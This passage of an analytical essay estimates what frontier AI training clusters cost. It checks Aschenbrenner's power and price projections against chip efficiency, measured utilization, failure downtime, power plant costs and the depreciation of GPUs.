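A reasonable central figure for a training cluster bought in late 2026 is $40 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Nvidia's $60 billion figure is what a customer might spend if it bought nearly everything Nvidia offers.

### Testing the 100-gigawatt cluster

We can check Aschenbrenner's table by dividing its costs by its power figures. The 2022 cluster cost $500 million and drew 10 megawatts, which is $50 billion per gigawatt. The 2030 cluster costs $1 trillion and draws 100 gigawatts, which is $10 billion per gigawatt. That is less than the $12.7 billion per gigawatt that Bernstein estimates for an empty site.

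The mismatch arises because Aschenbrenner holds power at 1 kilowatt per H100e while the cost of an H100e falls from $50,000 to $10,000. In Situational Awareness, he kept power constant because he thought chip designers had limited gains left once they had moved to the lowest usable precision, and he expected developers to use any efficiency breakthrough to get more computation from the same power.

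Efficiency has improved steadily since then, without any single breakthrough. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts of facility power, according to the SemiAnalysis estimate that Aschenbrenner cites. A Rubin rack provides about 640 H100e at 8-bit precision and draws 220 kilowatts, or 280 including its share of the site's other equipment, so each H100e needs 0.44 kilowatts. Efficiency therefore improved 3.2-fold in the nearly four years between the H100's release and the first production shipments of Rubin in August 2026. That is 1.34 times a year, the same rate that Pilz and colleagues measured in clusters up to early 2025.

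Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which uses satellite data, suggests that computing power per watt is growing slightly faster, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every 7 months since August 2024. This estimate is rough because it covers only two years and the site with the most power isn't always the one with the most computing capacity.

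Power per H100e depends heavily on the number format. At 16-bit precision, a Rubin GPU matches only about four H100s and needs roughly 0.97 kilowatts per H100e, no better than a GB200. Aschenbrenner's figure of 1 kilowatt would be about right in 2026 for developers who still train at 16 bits.

With 8-bit arithmetic and gains of 1.34 times a year from 2024, when developers finished the first clusters of about 100,000 H100s, the correction for 2030 is:

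*1.4 kW ÷ 1.34⁶ = 1.4 kW ÷ 5.79 = 0.24 kW per H100e*

*100 million H100e × 0.24 kW ≈ 24 GW*

*24 GW × $40 billion per GW ≈ $970 billion*

The same method works for the rows in between. The implied price uses Aschenbrenner's costs with 35% annual gains from 2024, except for the last row, which uses his $1 trillion figure.

| Year | H100e | Power in his table | Implied price per GW | Corrected power | Cost at $40B per GW |
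|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 0.1 GW | $50B | 0.14 GW | $5.6B |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | $27B | 0.78 GW | $31B |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | $15B | 4.3 GW | $174B |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | $10B | 24 GW | $970B |

The costs in the last column match his, at billions, tens of billions, hundreds of billions and $1 trillion. His costs are therefore consistent with his H100e figures, and only the power column needs changing.

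The opposite correction is to keep the 100 gigawatts and change the cost. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the cluster would cost $4 trillion, about four years of worldwide AI investment at the 2026 rate. At 0.24 kilowatts per H100e, it would have about 410 million H100e, 4.6 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4's cluster instead of 4. His remark about an efficiency breakthrough leads to this result, although he didn't change the cost to match. Bernstein expects worldwide shipments of AI equipment to need 43 gigawatts of data center power in 2027. At that rate, a 100-gigawatt cluster would take more than two years of shipments, and a 24-gigawatt cluster would take a little over half a year.

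The 24-gigawatt estimate depends on efficiency continuing to improve at the same pace. If each H100e in 2030 needs 0.45 kilowatts, as the projection by Pilz and colleagues implies, the cluster draws 45 gigawatts and costs $1.8 trillion. The 0.45-kilowatt figure now looks pessimistic for 8-bit training, since Rubin has already reached it. If efficiency improves at the faster rate in Epoch AI's data, the cluster draws about 16 gigawatts and costs $650 billion.

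The price of a gigawatt may not stay at $40 billion either. If it rises 8% with each generation, as in Bernstein's October comparison, two more generations would bring it to about $47 billion and the 2030 cluster to $1.1 trillion. Huang's doubling in five years is about 15% a year. Four more years at that rate would bring the price to $70 billion per gigawatt and the cluster to $1.7 trillion. But Nvidia's starting and ending figures may cover different sets of products, so the slower rate is easier to defend.

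### Other estimates and company plans

Informal estimates on AI forums fall in the same range. One puts a 5-gigawatt training system at about $200 billion, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for buildings, power and cooling. This is again $40 billion per gigawatt, close to the corrected 2028 row. An older estimate, scaled up from a 150-megawatt cluster that cost $4 billion, is 37 gigawatts for $1 trillion, or $27 billion per gigawatt. It is based on the cost of H100 clusters in 2024, before Blackwell and Rubin made a gigawatt more expensive.

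Few companies state both the cost and the power capacity of a project. The largest project with both figures is OpenAI's Stargate, at more than $400 billion for about seven gigawatts by Quartz's count. That is about $57 billion per gigawatt, close to Nvidia's figure. Stargate's sites will open over several years and use later, more expensive chips, which would explain some of the difference from Bernstein's estimates. At Stargate's rate, $1 trillion would buy about 17 gigawatts.

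Kress also described a campus in Portsmouth, where Nvidia and SoftBank Energy have secured land, power and buildings for 4.25 gigawatts that OpenAI will use. That is almost the corrected figure for 2028. The campus would cost about $170 billion at Bernstein's price for a Rubin site and $255 billion at Nvidia's. But OpenAI's 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware, spread over all its sites through 2030, is only half what the 2030 cluster needs.

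### What the power plants add

None of these totals covers a power plant big enough to run the site, though Bernstein's 2025 breakdown includes about 6%, or $2.1 billion per gigawatt, for generators and turbines. Aschenbrenner's $100 billion for gas plants is based on a cost of less than $1,000 per kilowatt.

New plants now cost much more. The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026) reports that Moody's Ratings expects US data centers to need 45 gigawatts of new generation through 2030 at a cost of $110 billion, or about $2,400 per kilowatt. (The $140 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars.) More than 30 of the 45 gigawatts would come from gas. If 30 gigawatts of gas cost only $1,000 per kilowatt, the other 15 gigawatts would have to cost over $5,000 per kilowatt, so Moody's is almost certainly assuming gas plants well above Aschenbrenner's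 price. The rate in Asterisk, $3,500 per kilowatt, is higher still.

At those two rates, power plants for a 24-gigawatt cluster would cost $59–85 billion. Aschenbrenner's $100 billion is slightly above that range because he priced each plant too low but counted about four times as many as the cluster needs.

A developer that builds its own power generation would therefore add 6–9% to the price of a gigawatt, or a little less if the site already has some of the turbines. The delay would matter more to the developer than the cost. Aschenbrenner wrote that a company can build an efficient gas plant in about two years, but in late 2025 Bernstein's analysts described large-scale power as a key bottleneck, with turbine makers such as Siemens Energy and GE Vernova still expanding their factories to meet demand.

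## Utilization and the price of a training run

Forecasters who price a cluster from the size of the model it will train usually assume that its chips reach 40% of their peak speed. Most of the measurements that developers published in 2026 are well below that. At 20%, the same training run needs a cluster that costs twice as much. Prices based on a cluster's gigawatts or H100e don't require this assumption, because they don't depend on how much training the cluster will do.

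### Three quantities called utilization

How much training a cluster does in a day depends on its MFU, the share of peak FLOP/s that does useful training arithmetic. Dean uses 40% for his headline figures, as Pilz and colleagues do, but his footnotes give 35% for pre-training and 20% for post-training. His table of the leading company's compute budget uses 30% throughout, which fits his estimate that pre-training took 60% of training compute in 2024. He expects post-training to take 60% by 2026, which would lower the average to 26%. At 26%, Agent-2's chips would deliver 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, not the 2 × 10²⁸ in his table.

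Power utilization is a site's average power draw as a share of its rated power. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site uses 71%, the average of four published estimates, and applies it only to the electricity bill. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $590 million a year. At full power it would cost about $830 million, a difference of less than 3% of the site's $8.5 billion annual cost.

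Utilization can also mean the share of a company's chips that goes to training, which falls from 40% to 20% in Dean's forecast. Epoch AI finds that AI's power demand splits about equally between training, experiments and serving users. A single run can use a much smaller share. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024.

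News reports often don't distinguish between these quantities. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that xAI, which has about 500,000 GPUs, had an MFU of around 11%, according to an internal memo. The article attributes low utilization partly to quiet periods while researchers study their results, so the 11% may include idle chips. A company that trained at 30% MFU and left its chips idle almost two-thirds of the time would also average 11%.

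Monitoring software adds to the confusion by reporting "GPU utilization", the share of time a chip is doing anything at all. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) describes almost 3,000 small training tests on six kinds of GPU. On an AMD chip, GPU utilization read 100% even when MFU was about 1%.

### What recent runs achieve

The 40% assumption suits the large runs of a few years ago. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Both companies were training dense models, which use all their weights for every token (a word or piece of a word). Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. They need less arithmetic, but the chips must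 still exchange a lot of data, which probably lowers MFU.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for a training run. Beam has 501 billion weights and uses 23.4 billion of them per token. The company pre-trained it on 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days. MFU was 21% when the run went smoothly and 18% on average, because the chips ran slowly after every restart. Only 77% of the elapsed time contributed to the finished model. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives a useful utilization of 14% of peak over the whole period.

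The number of training tokens offers a check on this, since each token takes about six operations per active weight:

*6 × 23.4 billion weights × 23.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

*6,144 chips × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 21.9 days = 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak*

The first figure is 13% of the second. Reflection AI also used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the others as spares for lower-priority jobs, so a buyer of whole racks would need 12.5% more racks than the chip count implies.

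NVIDIA's results are similar. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that training on a group of the company's own clusters averaged about 20% MFU over two weeks, against the 35–50% they consider healthy. In a separate set of 608 jobs on H100s, the average was 25%, and the nine largest jobs, with 5,888 GPUs each, averaged under 14%. Many of these jobs were probably research runs that nobody had tuned carefully, so a leading lab's main run should do better.

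Pedersen and colleagues also give a reason to distrust high figures. One 288-GPU job appeared to be among the best on the clusters, with a reported MFU of 54%, but its software had overestimated the arithmetic that the model's experts performed. The corrected MFU was 18%.

Later stages of training seem to be less efficient still. Reflection AI got 13.7% and then 7.7% while training Beam to handle longer texts. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a much smaller model, gives an average of 21% overall and well below 10% in post-training, less than half of Dean's 20%. The developers of a small model have less reason to optimise, though.

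These percentages also depend on how many bits the chips use for each number. Pedersen and colleagues followed a 6,144-GPU run that mixed 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Its engineers sometimes switched to 16-bit arithmetic alone while they looked for faults, and each GPU did about as much work per second as before. MFU rose only because a chip's peak speed is lower at 16 bits. So although peak speed doubles from 16 to 8 bits, a real run's throughput may increase by much less.

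For a well-run lab in 2026, 30% of the 16-bit peak is a reasonable central figure, with a range of 20% to 40%. The largest labs have more engineers to tune their runs than Reflection AI does, but a researcher at one of xAI's rivals told The Information that most of those rivals struggled to get past 40%.

### Time lost to failures

MFU is usually measured while a run is working, so a forecast should also allow for downtime. This correction used to be small. Llama 3's training on 16,384 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, but Meta still kept more than 90% of the time productive.

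Larger clusters lose more training time to failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta kept 95–97% of training time productive on about 32,000 GPUs. With 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes on average. In ordinary training, all the chips then have to stop and restart together, which takes about 10 minutes at that scale and leaves 8 productive minutes out of every 18, or 44%.

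They divide the cluster into groups of a few thousand GPUs, each of which trains its own copy of the model and regularly combines its results with the others'. When a chip fails, only its group restarts. This cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises productive time to 80%. At the same failure rate per chip, a million-GPU cluster would have a failure about every two minutes, so the clusters in the 2030 projections will need methods at least this good.

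Combining 30% MFU with 80–95% productive time gives 24–29% of peak. A forecaster who wants a single number for both effects could use 25%.

### From a target run to a cluster price

An estimate posted on an AI forum in spring 2025 shows how to get from a run to a price. It was a reply to the claim that a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars could train a "GPT-6-sized" model in 2028. OpenAI has typically used about 100 times as much computation for each new GPT generation, so two generations after GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be 2 × 10²⁹. The estimate assumes four months of training on Rubin Ultra, the Nvidia rack then planned for 2027, with a 16-bit speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s:

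*2 × 10²⁹ FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 40% × 10.4 million seconds) ≈ 30,000 racks*

*30,000 racks × $12 million ≈ $360 billion*

The $12 million includes each rack's share of the rest of the site. MFU and run length are both in the denominator, so the price moves in inverse proportion to each:

| MFU | 90 days | 120 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $350B | $260B | $175B | $86B |
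| 40% | $480B | $360B | $240B | $118B |
| 30% | $640B | $480B | $320B | $158B |
| 20% | $960B | $720B | $480B | $237B |
| 11% | $1.7T | $1.3T | $870B | $430B |

At 25%, the allowance for both MFU and failures, a 120-day run needs a $576 billion cluster.

The person whose claim prompted the estimate had put the GPT-6 run at about $6 billion. That is far below the cluster's $360 billion partly because it covers only the run. If the cluster lasts four years, a 120-day run uses about 8% of its life, or $30 billion. The $6 billion figure is also lower because it counts better algorithms as additional FLOP and so assumes less actual computation. Run length barely affects the run cost, but halving the MFU doubles it, because the run needs twice as many chips for the same time.

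The $12 million per rack now looks too low. The forum estimate put the cost of an ordinary Rubin rack at about $5 million, including its share of the site, but at Bernstein's October 2026 prices it costs about $11 million. Nvidia has announced that a Rubin Ultra rack will draw 600 kilowatts, so 30,000 of them would draw 18 gigawatts. At Bernstein's rate for a Rubin site, $51 billion per gigawatt delivered to the racks, the cluster would cost about $920 billion.

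With today's Rubin racks, the run would need about 167,000 racks and $1.9 trillion using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% MFU. Using 8-bit arithmetic at the same MFU, it would need 38,000 racks and $425 billion. The original $360 billion is about right for a developer that trains in 8-bit numbers and reaches 40% of the higher 8-bit peak. No developer in the published evidence has done this.

The company also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments. If a $360 billion training cluster is a third of its chips, all its chips together are worth about $1.1 trillion.

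### How long a run can last

Developers can keep the price down by training for longer, and so far they have. According to Epoch AI, training runs have grown 26% to 50% longer each year, and many now take more than 100 days. At those rates, a 100-day run in 2025 would grow to 320 to 760 days by 2030. Epoch AI expects growth of only 10% to 20% a year, because AI changes so fast that developers want to move on to the next model. Runs in 2030 would then last about 160 to 250 days, and the cluster in the forum estimate would cost $170 billion to $270 billion instead of $360 billion.

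Epoch AI uses this slower growth in a forecast it wrote with EPRI, an electricity research institute. In the forecast, training computation grows four- to fivefold a year, and better chips and longer runs absorb part of that growth. The largest run in 2030 draws 4 to 16 gigawatts. At $40 billion per gigawatt, a cluster that size would cost $160 billion to $640 billion. The forecast could be too high if developers refuse to train for longer, since they might use less computation instead of building bigger clusters.

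### Why the price of a given cluster doesn't change

Utilization does not affect the price in forecasts that start from the cluster. Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster has 100 million H100e and costs $1 trillion at any utilization. In 100 days it would do about 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic at 40% MFU and half as much at 20%. The same is true of the projection by Pilz and colleagues. In Dean's forecast, a lower MFU would change the training FLOP in the last column of his table but not the number of chips.

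Someone who thinks 40% MFU is too optimistic has reason to expect weaker models from a trillion-dollar cluster, but not a lower price. Lower MFU could even increase spending, because a company that wants a model of a particular size and gets half the MFU has to buy twice as many chips or train for twice as long.

### Epoch AI's "AI Manhattan Project"

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) ask what the US government could train by the end of 2027 if it pooled the country's AI chips. They assume it spends 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion a year, for three years, which is the same share of GDP it spent on the Apollo programme at its peak.

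They take 20% off for costs other than hardware, and assume that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year:

*0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) = $779 billion at first-year prices*

*$779 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar = 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s*

*1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s × 100 days × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP*

The 0.4 is model FLOP utilization (MFU), and the factor of 2 comes from training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. The cluster has about 17 million H100 equivalents and costs $732 billion, including the 20% for other costs.

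Changing the assumptions doesn't change the $732 billion, but it greatly changes the number of FLOP. The hardware budget is $586 billion, or about $34,000 per H100e, which is expensive by late-2026 standards. At $15,000 per H100e, the late-2026 price for 8-bit training, the same budget buys 39 million H100e, enough for 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 40% utilization. A developer that trains in 16-bit numbers pays about $25,000 per H100e and gets 23 million. If it also loses enough time that utilization falls to 25%, it gets only 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

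Berg and Ho make a second estimate of the number of chips from Nvidia's revenue and the US share of the world's AI computing power. They count $99 billion of existing hardware and add about $230 billion a year, which comes to about 27 million H100e. In the text they write that these chips would do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. But their own assumptions, a 40% MFU and a doubling of speed from 8-bit precision, give 1.9 × 10²⁹, which matches their main result of 2 × 10²⁹. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would take an MFU of about 64%.

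Twenty-seven million H100e for one project is more than the whole world had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. It puts the number in operation then at 16 million and total sales up to then at about 20 million.

### Whether low MFU saves power

Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts. They start from an eight-chip H100 server that draws 10.2 kilowatts, add 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. Then they multiply by a utilization of 0.4. Without the utilization factor, the cluster would need 18.5 gigawatts.

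Scaling a chip's power in proportion to its MFU isn't justified, because the chip also uses electricity to move data and while waiting for it. A chip at 40% MFU therefore draws much more than 40% of its full power. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, an A100 drew 307 watts at 28% MFU and still drew 189 watts at 0.4%. If power fell in proportion to MFU, the second figure would have been about 4 watts. They tested single GPUs, so their results leave out the electricity used by network switches.

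The formula also gives odd results because it applies the 0.4 MFU to power. The MFU has already reduced the FLOP that the cluster delivers, and using it again implies that a badly run cluster needs a smaller power supply. Doubling the MFU would double the gigawatts for the same chips.

Berg and Ho may have meant 0.4 as the share of rated power that the site draws. That would still be much lower than the 71% in Epoch AI's site model, and an average is the wrong figure for sizing a site's power supply. The chips in a training run work in step, so they tend to reach their highest power draw together, and the supply has to cover that peak. Epoch AI's later estimates of data center power use assume peak operation. The 71% is useful for estimating the electricity bill, where an 18.5-gigawatt site would count as about 13 gigawatts of constant use.

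The hardware's value also supports the higher figure, 18.5 gigawatts. About $790 billion of hardware works out to $43 billion per gigawatt at that capacity, compared with more than $100 billion at 7.4 gigawatts, far above any published estimate.

This matters for their conclusion that electricity wouldn't hold the project back. They point out that 7.4 gigawatts is less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants the US was due to add in 2027, but 18.5 gigawatts is more than twice that. They also suggest expanding a site already under construction at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and taking power from nearby plants. Supplying 7.4 gigawatts this way would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, while 18.5 gigawatts would take about 10% or 29%.

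Newer chips make up some of the difference. If all 27 million H100e were in Rubin racks, at 0.44 kilowatts each for 8-bit training, the project would need about 12 gigawatts. That is still about a third more than the planned gas plants could supply, even if they all supplied a single site.

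## How long a cluster lasts and what it costs per year

A $1 trillion cluster costs about $430 billion a year if the owner scraps its servers after two years, and about $180 billion a year if the owner keeps them for seven. The servers' useful life doesn't change the headline price in a scenario, but it has a large effect on who could afford to pay it.

### The capital recovery formula

The standard way to spread a price over time is to find the equal yearly payment that would pay off the equipment, with interest, by the end of its life. That payment is the price multiplied by a capital recovery factor:

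*capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)*

Here n is the useful life in years and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect on their money. With no interest, the factor would be 1/n, so a machine that lasts five years would cost a fifth of its price each year. Interest raises the factor above 1/n.

In its model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility. Both fit a discount rate of about 7%, with a life of five years for the servers and twelve for the facility:

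*0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻⁵) = 0.07 ÷ 0.287 = 0.244*

*0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻¹²) = 0.07 ÷ 0.556 = 0.126*

Other pairs of lifetime and rate give the same factors. Six years at 12%, for example, also comes to 0.24, but Epoch AI's results for other lifetimes rule that pair out. Its total of about $8.5 billion a year rises to $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. At 12%, going from six years to seven would lower the factor by only 0.024, so saving $1.5 billion would require about $60 billion of hardware, twice what a gigawatt needs.

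The model's hardware bill must be below the $30 billion in Epoch AI's separate construction cost estimate. With $30 billion of hardware and $14 billion of facility, the two factors would give $9.1 billion a year before electricity. About $25 billion of hardware fits better. It reproduces exactly the $7 billion a year for a seven-year life and gives $12 billion a year for a three-year life, a little under Epoch AI's figure. Either way, losing two years of life costs the owner more than twice as much as gaining two years saves.

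### The yearly cost of a $1 trillion cluster

Bernstein's October estimate for a Rubin site and Epoch AI's construction estimate both put 68% of the price in computing hardware. On that split, a $1 trillion cluster has $680 billion of servers and networking and $320 billion of buildings, power equipment and cooling:

*$680 billion × 0.244 + $320 billion × 0.126 = $206 billion a year*

At $40 billion per gigawatt, the cluster has a facility power of 25 gigawatts. If it draws 71% of that on average and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, as in Epoch AI's model, electricity adds $13 billion a year. The total is about $220 billion a year before maintenance, staff and taxes, more than four times what OpenAI plans to spend on all its compute in 2026. A 100-day training run that used the whole cluster would account for $60 billion of that total.

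The next table changes only the life of the servers:

| Server life | Capital recovery factor | Servers and networking | Total with facility and electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.553 | $376B | $430B |
| 3 years | 0.381 | $259B | $310B |
| 4 years | 0.295 | $201B | $250B |
| 5 years | 0.244 | $166B | $220B |
| 6 years | 0.210 | $143B | $200B |
| 7 years | 0.186 | $126B | $180B |

The discount rate matters less. At 10% instead of 7%, the five-year total rises by $20 billion.

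### The lives that the scenarios assume

Aschenbrenner never states a useful life, but in Situational Awareness he prices GPT-4's cluster at two to three years of rent, which implies one. Rent of $219 million a year is 44% of the cluster's $500 million price, which at 7% interest corresponds to a life of 2.6 years. If the hardware cost $800 million, as Cottier and colleagues estimate, the same rent would take about 4.4 years to pay for it, even if none of the money went on electricity. That is longer than the two to three years he uses.

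Dean applies his four-year chip life only to the world's stock of chips, not to a company's costs, but his cost figures are compatible with it. OpenBrain's $100 billion in 2027, spread over an average of 11 million H100e, is about $9,100 per H100e. If each H100e cost $20,000 on average, recovering that over four years, plus a share of the facility and electricity, would come to about $7,000 a year. The cloud provider would keep the rest, a bit under a quarter of the rent, to cover staff, upkeep and profit.

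### How Cottier and colleagues charge a run for its chips

The cost of a single training run needs a different method, because the chips still have value when the run ends. Cottier and colleagues tie that value to progress in hardware, since an old chip can't be worth much more than a new one that does the same work. 32-bit computing power per dollar had been improving by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so they assume a chip's value falls at that rate, or 28% a year.

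*value at start of run = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)*

*cost charged to the run ≈ value at start × length of run in years × 0.322*

The 0.322 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. Using it slightly overstates the loss on long runs, giving 32% for a full year when the exact figure is 28%.

GPT-4's three-month training run, for example, ended in August 2022. The A100 came out in May 2020, and Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery, so the run began about 1.75 years into the chips' life, when the $800 million of hardware was worth $455 million. Three months of depreciation at 0.322 per year took off another $37 million, and electricity accounts for most of the difference between that and their $40 million estimate. The method doesn't assign the $345 million of value lost before training to any particular run.

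The cost estimates don't depend much on the depreciation rate. They fall by 15% on average at 0.10 orders of magnitude a year and rise by 10% at 0.18. Even at 0.3, which would halve a chip's value every year, they rise by only 30%. With faster depreciation, a run uses up a larger share of the chips' value, but the chips are also worth less when the run starts.

Cottier and colleagues leave out hardware failures. They cite a 384-chip cluster that had one or two failures a week. If two chips had died each week, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years, but Cottier and colleagues expect that Nvidia repaired or replaced most of the faulty ones under warranty.

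### What cloud companies put in their accounts

Companies that own data centers have to estimate the useful life of their equipment for their accounts, and for years they lengthened those estimates. theCUBE Research lists Amazon's server life at three years until 2019, four in 2020, five in 2022 and six in 2024. Alphabet and Microsoft both went from four years to six in 2023. But in early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment back to five years because of the pace of progress in AI, while Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026).

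Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, called the longer depreciation lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that they would understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to National Law Review, he considers a life of two to three years realistic. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they see them stay in use that long.

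Cooper thinks the accusation doesn't follow from the evidence. Useful life in accounting is how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can honestly give different figures for the same server. A company that plans to sell after three years should subtract the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates, which narrows the gap between the two companies' yearly charges. And a company that picks too long a life eventually has to correct it, as Amazon did when it recorded about $920 million of charges on equipment it retired early.

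Depreciation errors come to light, but only after several years of overstated profits. Cooper worries that US rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of a data center separately, so short-lived parts can be grouped with longer-lived ones. A cluster's building may outlast two sets of servers, so a single blended lifespan would understate the cost of the early years.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Fortune (2026) reports that Brightman, an investment researcher, considers an asset obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital. By that test, he finds that AI hardware has a much shorter life than the five or six years used in company accounts. Amazon's Andy Jassy defends the five-to-six-year figure in a letter to shareholders. Brightman's test is right for deciding whether to buy a chip, but an owner who has already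 bought one should keep it running for as long as it earns more than it costs to run, which is usually much longer.

### Whether the chips wear out

Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces many claims that AI chips last at most three years to a single 2024 post, in which an anonymous investor quoted an unnamed Google architect. The quote probably came from a paid interview with a research firm. The architect was guessing about chips under constant heavy use and gave no failure rates.

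Measured rates are much lower. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites an academic cluster called Delta, whose operators replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. The H100 figure is weak evidence because it is based on about two replacements among 608 chips over 146 days. In a larger sample at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 27,756 V100s, Nvidia's generation before the A100, ran at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4% ever had an uncorrectable memory error. Zeoli also rejects the 9% yearly failure rate that people often quote from Meta's Llama 3 run. That rate is based on the 220 of 419 interruptions that Meta traced to faulty GPUs or their memory. Meta counted interruptions, not replaced chips, and a software repair and restart fixes most memory errors.

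Titan, an older Oak Ridge machine, did worse where cooling was poor. Goedecke reports that over 95% of its GPUs in the best-cooled position survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from a little over 60% to above 90%, depending on how high the GPU sat. Newer chips draw far more power, so they could fail sooner than either machine's. Still, a physical life of three years looks much too short. Google has shut down its last P100s after nine years, and Zeoli says that no older generation left the cloud because its chips had stopped working.

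### What old chips rent and sell for

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, makes the best case against long chip lives in *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP, 2025). He accepts that a chip can move from training to serving users and then to cheaper work, but doubts that enough buyers exist for this to support a five- or six-year life. He argues that Nvidia's sales have outgrown the market for used chips, each new generation undercuts the last, and anyone who buys an old chip also needs power and cooling for it. He also notes that by December 2025 the rent for an H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10, and for an A100 to $1.35, which he describes as running costs plus a small margin.

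Rents have since risen, which weakens his case. Zeoli reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 the following March. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the trading platform Ornn put the hourly rate at $3.28 in September 2026, up 22% in a month. Rates vary between indexes. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual deals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices.

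Kshirsagar's account of running costs also looks wrong. An H100 drawing 1.4 kilowatts at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour uses about 12 cents of electricity an hour. Zeoli puts the full cash cost of running an A100, including rented data center space, at about $0.40 an hour, while A100s rent for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour. So the A100, a six-year-old chip, still earns about three times what it costs to run.

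The rise in H100 rents may come from a shortage. 정 links it to companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips, and rents could fall again if supply catches up. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives a longer-lasting reason, that cheap models anyone can download run well on older GPUs. But Ornn makes its money trading computing power, and a few months of high rents aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

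Resale prices give less support to optimistic estimates of how long chips keep their value. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked second-hand prices and found that by March 2026 an A100 had lost 84% of its launch price and a V100 had lost 99.4%, leaving it worth $60. The A100's price fell 27% a year, almost exactly the rate that Cottier and colleagues assume. The V100's fell 48% a year. At their rate, it would still have sold for about $800. Nvidia's main software dropped support for the V100 in August 2025, which probably explains part of the difference. These prices suggest that a constant yearly rate works for about six years and then overstates a chip's value.

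The A100's resale price is also strangely low compared with its rent. At 70% utilization, a chip that clears $0.62 to $1.18 an hour makes $3,800 to $7,200 a year, yet a used one costs $1,900. The rented chips may be the 80-gigabyte version, while the resale price is for the 40-gigabyte one, but a gap this wide more likely means that few buyers have anywhere to put a used chip, as Kshirsagar argued. Rajgopal (2026) argues more generally in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip's value to its owner can differ widely from its value to a buyer, and that neither proves the depreciation schedule correct.

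Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* cites a comparison by the analyst Azeem Azhar that depends on how long the equipment is assumed to last. AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than the $21 billion of depreciation that the industry recorded. The $21 billion assumes a life of five or six years. With a life of three years, depreciation would have been $35–42 billion for the quarter. The $25 billion also has to cover power and staff.

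### Why better chips retire working ones

Nobody will pay much more to rent an old chip than it costs to get the same work from a new one. If a dollar buys 35% more computing power each year, the rent on an old chip should fall by about 26% a year, while the cost of running it stays the same. The chip stops being worth running when the two meet:

*years left = ln(rent ÷ running cost) ÷ ln(yearly gain in price-performance)*

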